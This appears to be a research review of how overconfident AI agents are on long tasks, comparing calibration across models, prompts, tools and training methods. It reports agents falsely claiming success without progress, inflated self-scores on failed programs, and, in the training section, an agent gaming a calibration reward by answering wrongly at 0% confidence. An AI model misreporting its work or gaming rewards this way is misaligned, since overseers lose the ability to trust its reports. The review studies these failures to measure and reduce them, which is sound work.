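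Some agents may report success because that is how they end a run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in simulated physical environments, found many reports of success from agents that had made no progress. It concludes that their behavior can't show whether they misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop. In contrast, one model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 runs but didn't report success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Those missing reports don't show that it doubted its success.

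## Whether stronger models are less overconfident

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of a set of tasks and states 75% confidence on average. Its successor succeeds on 60% of the same tasks and states 85%. The gap between confidence and success falls from 45 points to 25, even though the new agent is more confident and may be no better at estimating its own limits. If users then give it harder tasks and it succeeds on 30% of them while still stating 85% confidence, the gap grows to 55 points.

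A change in the gap has two parts:

change in gap = change in mean confidence − change in success rate

In the example, confidence rises by 10 percentage points and success by 30, so the gap between them shrinks by 20. Measuring overconfidence in odds doesn't remove the problem. The old agent overstated its odds of success sevenfold. The new one overstates them about fourfold on the same tasks, but thirteenfold on the harder ones.

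The stronger agent's smaller gap between stated confidence and success rate on the original tasks helps anyone who keeps using it for them, but it isn't evidence of better self-knowledge. Such evidence would require the agent to state lower confidence at the same success rate, or to distinguish its successes from its failures more accurately.

### Single-step coding problems

Barkan and colleagues compared models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each problem in one attempt, and warned it that a failure could later have very serious consequences. Separately, they had the model try to solve the problem.

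Every model overestimated its success. When the models in each family were ordered by their average score on four tests of coding, science and general knowledge, overconfidence fell with each step up the Claude family but showed no trend among the GPT or Llama models. AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, also appeared to rise only in the Claude family, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

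The Claude result is harder to interpret because one of the four tests was BigCodeBench itself. A model that solves more of these problems ranks higher, and its gap shrinks automatically unless its confidence also rises. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improved judgment, because higher success alone wouldn't produce it. If the stronger GPT and Llama models also solved more of the problems, as one would expect, their confidence must have risen about as much as their success.

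The series of nine paid programming jobs comes closer to isolating judgment because Barkan and colleagues gave every model a 50% base rate of success, so any difference between the models' gaps comes from confidence. They drew the jobs from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with some substitutions for two models released later.

More capable models tended to learn more from the results of earlier jobs, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Claude Sonnet model. The Sonnet models' profits rose mainly because they declined more jobs, since their ability to recognize which jobs they could do, measured by AUROC, improved only slightly. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, but its average forecast had fallen much less than its acceptance rate.

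The selected problems exclude those that only the stronger models can solve, so they provide little evidence of how well these models judge work near the limit of their ability. Each task also required a single piece of code, so the experiment can't show whether stronger models handle longer tasks better.

### Agents of different strengths

Stronger models weren't clearly better at predicting their own success in the multi-step software repairs that Barkan and colleagues studied. Models that completed more repairs typically didn't have a higher AUROC, and reasoning models did no better than the others. GPT-4o, the only model whose overconfidence fell substantially during the work, was the weakest of the ten.

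Kaddour and colleagues also saw no clear pattern among their three models, though these differ in architecture and training as well as in scale. The models' success rates were fairly close, at 22% to 35%, so their overconfidence differed mostly because their confidence did. Before the run, the gap between confidence and success rate was 40 points wider for Gemini 3 Pro than for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's higher confidence accounts for 35 of those points and its lower success rate for the other 5. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded most often, but after the run its gap was 5 points wider than Claude's.

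Li and colleagues tested open-weight models with a much wider range of sizes on long searches. The table gives the AUROC of each model's confidence at the end of its runs. Four of the models use only some of their parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so the table gives both their total parameters and the number used per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | BrowseComp | Chinese BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
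|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The smallest model, a Qwen, ranked its outcomes better by AUROC than the largest, Kimi, on all three sets of questions. Total size may be a poor guide to strength here, since Kimi has 37 times as many parameters but uses only slightly more of them per token. The number used per token doesn't predict AUROC either, since the second Qwen model uses the fewest and does better than Kimi on two of the three sets.

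On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the larger Qwen model had a higher AUROC than the smaller one halfway through (0.78 against 0.66), but the two were almost equal by the end (0.87 and 0.85). With only 89 tasks, even the halfway difference is uncertain. Li and colleagues report the confidence gap only as an average over models, so their results don't show whether the larger models were less overconfident.

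### Self-scores for rebuilt programs

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* includes newer models in its program-rebuilding experiments. The agents scored their own finished programs from 0 to 100 without access to the official tests. The older pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, overrated their programs by an average of 20%, counted in the table as 20 points for each model. The table's last column is the average true score plus the average error.

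| Model | Average share of tests passed | Average error of self-score | Implied average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | about +20 | about 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | about +20 | about 81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | −11 to −15 | 82 to 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | +7 | 89 |

On average, both families became less overconfident because their programs improved, not because they rated themselves lower. Claude's programs improved by about 32 points while its self-score hardly changed, so it went from overrating them to underrating them. GPT's programs improved by about 21 points while its self-score rose by about 8, so its error shrank by 13.

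The individual scores also provide little evidence that stronger models judge their own work more accurately. The older models seemed to guess a similar score whatever the true result, and rated even failed programs highly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%, while Opus 5 gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. When Opus 5 and Sol rebuilt the software behind the PHP programming language, both recognized that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70%. Their programs scored 7% and 14.5%.

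Opus 5's underconfidence may also be partly due to its high scores. Its true score averaged 97%, so its self-scores could be at most 3 points too high on average, but they could be too low by much more. Even random errors in its self-scores would have made it look underconfident.

The post doesn't state how many runs the self-scores cover, and the two pairs of models received different prompts for them. The older models had to print a score before they stopped, based on their "own sense of effort", while the newer ones answered a separate question about how well they had done. The change in wording could explain part of the difference between the pairs.

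The self-scores predict the share of tests passed, not the chance of success, so the errors in the table aren't overconfidence gaps. An agent that correctly expects to pass 86% of the tests should put its chance of passing all of them near zero.

### Calibration by release date

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, contains 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and running code. The second, from τ-bench, contains 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, and the final state of a database determines success. Each agent attempted every task five times. After finishing a run, it reviewed the record and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

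Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, and Claude models improved the most. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On the airline tasks, however, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved at all, though modestly.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers' later stages of training have become better at reducing overconfidence. They may be right, but their measure of calibration, ECE, also improves when an overconfident agent succeeds more often at the same confidence. Accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks over the period, which probably explains some of the improvement in ECE.

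Discrimination improved less consistently. AUROC generally rose on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stayed flat or fell, including in some of the newest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model built for speed and low cost, was among the agents best able to raise their accuracy on GAIA by declining low-confidence questions, along with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could do this better than chance, and only modestly.

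A stronger agent can have a lower AUROC even if it is just as good at noticing its mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40, makes an obvious mistake on 40 and makes a hidden mistake on 20. It states 30% confidence after an obvious mistake and 90% otherwise, so the gap between its average confidence and its success rate is 26 points, and its AUROC is 0.83. A stronger agent avoids the obvious mistakes and solves 80 tasks, but still makes the 20 hidden mistakes. It states 90% every time. Its gap is 10 points, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its remaining failures come from mistakes that neither agent notices.

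This could explain why calibration improved on GAIA while AUROC did not. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that the results differ from those on the airline tasks because models are worse at anticipating the difficulties of open-ended web work. Both explanations could be true.

GAIA's tasks also vary in length, with three difficulty levels that require one or two steps, three to five, and six or more. On average, calibration and AUROC were modestly worse at the harder levels, though models varied considerably. Claude models' confidence stayed close to their success rate as tasks became more complex. All models succeeded less often at harder levels, and the accuracy gap between the best and weaker models was widest at the hardest level. A weaker agent therefore has to lower its confidence more to stay calibrated on harder tasks.

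This comes closer than the other agent studies to comparing short and long tasks. But the levels also differ in the tools and reasoning they require, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Faulty tests can make agents look more overconfident than they are. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration was markedly better on those 26, because with a wrong answer key, an agent that is confident and correct is marked as failing. The problem gets worse as models improve. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, an agent that solves every task can score only about 90%, so it looks 10 points overconfident if it states 100% confidence.

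The corrected set is small, however. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error for one agent is about 4 points if its repeated attempts at a task are independent, and about 10 if they always have the same result. Small differences between neighboring models on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Finding mistakes in the longest runs

An agent can lower its confidence after a mistake only if it notices the mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models find errors in recorded runs. Human experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. In one run, for example, an agent accepted a customer's claim without using a tool to check it. The models then labeled the same steps, and the researchers checked whether each model identified the first harmful step in a run, or correctly labeled no step harmful.

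Stronger models generally did better. Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning was right about the first error in 65.8% of runs, while Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was right in 38.9% without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning usually helped, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.5% with it, lower than the chat version of the same model, which scored 61.1%.

Fan and colleagues also examined the longest quarter of the runs in each of their four sets of tasks. Every model did worse on these runs, and accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. The most capable models generally declined less than the smaller open-weight ones. Gemini 3 Flash was a partial exception, staying relatively stable with extended reasoning but dropping substantially without it.

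Length may not be the only reason for the decline. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four sets, so the longest runs probably contained more errors. A model that never reports an error is right only about flawless runs. If 60% of ordinary runs and 30% of the longest ones were flawless, its accuracy would fall from 60% to 30% even if it ignored the steps entirely. The researchers broke down the mistakes of two models in detail, and both too often labeled steps helpful, the open-weight Qwen3-30B more so than Gemini. This bias could make weaker models' accuracy fall further on the longest runs even if length didn't affect their ability to find errors.

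The results still give some reason to expect stronger models to judge long runs better. But the models mostly judged other models' work, and they gave labels instead of probabilities of success. The software-repair studies found that an agent can judge its own work differently from work someone else presents to it, and that an assessor can become more doubtful without getting better at predicting the outcome.

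### Stronger and weaker models at equal length and success

None of these studies compares overconfidence between stronger and weaker agents with both the required length and the base rate of success held fixed. The comparison on paid programming jobs held the base rate fixed but required only one step. The GAIA results are separated by difficulty level, but success rates differ between models.

Researchers could give a weaker and a stronger agent different tasks of the same length, say about 20 steps, chosen so that each agent succeeds on half of its own set. The stronger agent's tasks would be harder but not longer. If both agents then stated 75% confidence, they would be equally overconfident, and if the stronger agent was less overconfident on shared tasks, that would be due to its higher success rate. If the stronger agent instead stated 60%, it would be better at recognizing the limits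 of its ability. It might also state 85%, perhaps because it succeeds so often on ordinary work that it doesn't recognize when a task is unusually hard.

Repeating the comparison with tasks of 10 and 40 steps, again with 50% success, would show whether any effect of length on confidence is smaller in stronger models. To find out how much less overconfident a stronger model is on the work that people already delegate, researchers would also need to give all the agents the same tasks and report confidence and success separately.

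## Whether prompts, tools or training change the result

An agent's overconfidence on long tasks may partly depend on how researchers ask for its confidence, which tools it has and how its developers trained it. A change that lowers its confidence by the same amount on every task makes it less overconfident, but its overconfidence still grows just as fast with length. To slow that growth, a change has to lower confidence more on long tasks than on short ones. The studies below tested changes to prompts, tools or training without sorting tasks by required length, so they provide only indirect evidence about that growth.

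### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried two prompts for reviewing finished repairs. The ordinary prompt asked how likely the repair was to be correct. The second told the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate.

In one task, a repair to the book catalogue OpenLibrary was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave the repair an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer gave it a 25% chance because it noticed that the code that prepares the results would leave out the new field.

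The table shows each measure with the ordinary prompt and then with the bug-finding prompt. The last two columns show how many percentage points average confidence fell on repairs that worked and on repairs that failed.

| Model | Gap | ECE | AUROC | Fall on successes | Fall on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 → 26 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 → 40 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 | 18 |
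| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 → 20 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 | 16 |

The prompt improved calibration for all three models, at $0.52 per review instead of $0.23. Lowering every estimate equally would also have improved calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop in confidence separately for successes and failures. GPT's confidence fell almost equally on both, so the prompt made it more cautious without helping it recognize failures. Gemini's and Claude's fell more on failures, which suggests that they found real problems, though neither difference is statistically significant with 100 tasks.

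Even a prompt that lowers confidence more on failures than on successes would do little to flatten a trend. Suppose 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones succeed, and the prompt lowers Claude's confidence by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures at both lengths. Its average confidence then falls by about 10 points on short tasks and 14 on long ones. If overconfidence grew by 40 points from short to long tasks without the prompt, it would still grow by about 36 with it. For GPT, the growth would hardly change.

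### Correcting the numbers afterwards

For GPT, a statistical correction worked better than the new prompt. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which converts a stated confidence s into a corrected probability:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The constants a and b are chosen to fit known outcomes. Changing b shifts all the estimates up or down, and changing a spreads them out or squeezes them together. Neither change affects AUROC as long as a is positive. The correction reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

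The figure of 0.01 probably overstates how well the correction would work on new tasks. Even a forecaster who correctly gave each of 100 new tasks a 35% chance of success would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, so the constants were probably fitted to the same tasks used to measure the 0.01.

Applying the same correction to every estimate may also fail to remove a gap that varies with task length. The agent described earlier states 85% on short tasks and succeeds on 80%, but states 75% on long tasks and succeeds on 30%. With equal numbers of short and long tasks, its average gap is 25 points. Subtracting 25 points from every estimate makes its estimates 20 points too low on short tasks and 20 points too high on long ones, so its overconfidence still grows by 40 points.

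Platt scaling could correct this agent by turning 85% into 80% and 75% into 30%. This works only because the agent states different confidence on short and long tasks. If it stated 75% on every task, a correction based on confidence alone would have to give them all the same estimate. The best single estimate would be 55%, which is 25 points too low on short tasks and 25 points too high on long ones. A correction fitted only to short tasks would raise 75% to 80%, which is 50 points too high on long tasks.

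The same problem arises within a run. GPT's average estimate was 39 points too high after the run but only 12 points too high at the 75% checkpoint. Subtracting 39 points at the checkpoint too would give an average estimate of about 8%, although 35% of the runs succeed. A correction therefore needs to account for the task's length and when the forecast is made, and fitting it requires enough verified outcomes from long tasks.

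### Search and code execution

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, argue that the effect of tools on overconfidence depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on factual questions with a search tool and on mathematics problems with a tool for running Python code. The model answered in three ways: without the tool, with a prompt explaining the tool, and after reinforcement learning on using the tool. (In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and is adjusted towards those that earn a higher reward.)

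The table shows the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions that it got wrong all three ways. This confidence rose with search and fell with code. The last three columns give a rough estimate of the overconfidence gap, calculated by subtracting the success rate on all questions from the confidence in wrong answers.

| Questions and tool | Confidence in wrong answers: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Rough gap: no tool | Prompted | Trained |
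|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% | 72 | 56 | 52 |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% | 85 | 87 | 69 |
| AIME 2025, code | 97% | 90% | 88% | 81 | 85 | 68 |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% | 34 | 43 | 12 |

The rough gap assumes that the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. This seems reasonable for the trained agents, because their reported ECEs are within about 3 points of the rough gap.

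The gap between confidence and success rate can move in a different direction from confidence in wrong answers. Search made the model more confident when it was wrong, but it also raised the success rate on Natural Questions from 16% to 43%, so the gap probably shrank. Code made the model less confident when it was wrong, but the untrained model also solved fewer problems with code. Its success rate on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fell from 12% to 4%, so the gap probably grew slightly. Only the trained agents with code had a clearly smaller gap, and part of that improvement may come from the training rather than the tool.

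Xuan and colleagues suggest that the two tools give different feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search usually returns something even when it doesn't answer the question. An agent may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right. However, being able to run code does not guarantee good calibration. The agents that Barkan and colleagues followed through software repairs could run code throughout, and all of them were overconfident.

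Earlier reports that browsing worsens calibration may reflect lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Xuan and colleagues cite OpenAI's BrowseComp paper of April 2025 as finding higher calibration errors in agents with tools. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reported that DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65% when it could search the web, while its accuracy fell from 23% to 8%. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence also fell, from about 82% to 73%. The calibration error would then have risen because search reduced accuracy more than confidence.

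Newer models with the same search tool differ widely in calibration. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave each model up to ten searches per question on 300 difficult questions about Korea. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 30% or 31% correctly, but their calibration errors were 18%, 27% and 38%. Neither the tool nor the success rate can explain these differences. No model was tested without search, so the results don't show how search itself affected calibration.

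A change in the mix of tools could look like an effect of length. Suppose an agent is overconfident by 20 points on tasks it can check by running code and by 50 points on tasks that rely on search, regardless of length. If 80% of the short tasks can be checked by running code and 80% of the long tasks rely on search, average overconfidence is 26 points on short tasks and 44 on long ones. If the long tasks involved more testing instead, overconfidence would appear to shrink with length. Researchers can avoid this by comparing short and long tasks that need the same tools in similar proportions.

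### Learning from earlier failures

Agents might also become less overconfident if they learn how their previous work turned out. Barkan and colleagues tested this with the series of nine paid programming jobs. They used each of the 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable jobs once, so earlier results did not help predict whether the next job was solvable, and the best average forecast was always 50%.

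The prompt told models that accepting a job and failing it was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more careful afterwards. GPT-4.1's average forecast still barely changed over the nine jobs, and its profit stayed near zero.

Even the models that lowered their forecasts stayed above 50% on average, but this could have happened even if they took the evidence into account. Suppose a forecaster begins with an 80% estimate and gives it as much weight as ten previous results. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should be (8 + 4) / (10 + 8), or 67%, which is still too high because eight results aren't enough to correct it fully. A model that declines jobs learns even less, because it never finds out whether it would have succeeded at them. GPT-4.1's forecast is harder to defend because it barely changed.

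The experiment also gives some reason to take stated confidence seriously. Each model usually accepted jobs when its forecast was above a certain level and declined them otherwise. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, and that poor decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high. However, the models had to write each forecast immediately before deciding, which may have encouraged them to make the two consistent.

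Each job took only one step, but similar feedback might reduce any increase in overconfidence with task length if agents received reliable results for each part of a long task. Experience of short tasks could instead make the increase steeper. For example, an agent might learn that it succeeds on 80% of short tasks, then state 80% confidence on long tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated on the short tasks but overconfident by 50 percentage points on the long ones.

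### Training agents to forecast

Training can change an agent's forecasts more than prompts do, but it can also change how well the agent performs its task. Xuan and colleagues first trained search agents with a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of their confidence. The 3B agent's expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its success rate fell from 43% to 22%. Wrong and correct answers earned the same reward when given with 0% confidence, so the agent could avoid a penalty by answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. A revised reward that always valued correct answers more highly kept the success rate at 46%, but the ECE was 0.30.

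Training with the revised reward also improved calibration on mathematics problems, but calibration still depended heavily on difficulty. ECE fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and from 0.15 to 0.06 on the easier MATH-500. The difference between the two sets was 54 points before training and 52 afterwards. If training affected long and short tasks in the same way, it would reduce overconfidence on both but hardly change how much overconfidence grows with task length.

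Hathidara trained his Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld to forecast whether its current attempt would succeed. After each attempt, the agent received a calibration reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for every step, where c was the confidence it stated at that step and Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. It also received a reward for completing the task. Training lasted 120 rounds, each with six attempts at four tasks.

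He tested four versions of the calibration reward on 128 new tasks. Across all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. A control agent, rewarded for completing tasks and stating its confidence in the right format, had an ECE of 0.43, so the improvement came from the calibration reward.

Much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Average confidence over all steps fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was about 5%. A constant forecast of 5% would therefore have had an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero.

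The agent learned to recognize difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But training did not detectably improve how well the agent distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task.

Whether calibration holds late in a run depends on the reward version. The first version in the table includes a small bonus for keeping confidence away from 0% and 100%. The second gives successes and failures equal weight and includes a bonus for varying confidence between steps. The gaps are approximate, and "early steps" means the first three of each attempt.

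| Agent | Gap in early steps | Gap over all steps | ECE in early steps | ECE over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +28 | +42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| First version | 0 | +11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Second version | −10 | +3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Both versions greatly reduced overconfidence over the whole run, but neither was well calibrated throughout. The first agent's confidence averaged 19% in the early steps, which was about right, and 16% across all steps. It should have fallen further, because an attempt still unfinished after many steps will probably fail. The second agent's average confidence across all steps was closer to the success rate, but only because the agent was too pessimistic from the start.

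The evidence from other environments is weaker. Hathidara trained a separate agent in TextWorld, where it became better at telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones during the first three steps, but not over the whole run. He could not separate the effect of the calibration reward from the effect of the agent stating its confidence in the right format more often. In the simulated shop WebShop, the agents succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, too few to judge the effect. A 14B agent in ALFWorld had a slightly higher AUROC after training, but the difference could be due to chance. Each online training result comes from a single training run.

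All the ALFWorld attempts ended within 30 steps, so the results don't show whether the improvement would carry over to longer tasks. An agent that has learned to start with a forecast of about 19% would be overconfident by about 14 percentage points on longer tasks where it succeeds only 5% of the time, unless it recognized that they were harder. Training on tasks of many lengths could teach it to lower its forecast for longer tasks, but testing that would require tasks longer than any in the training set.
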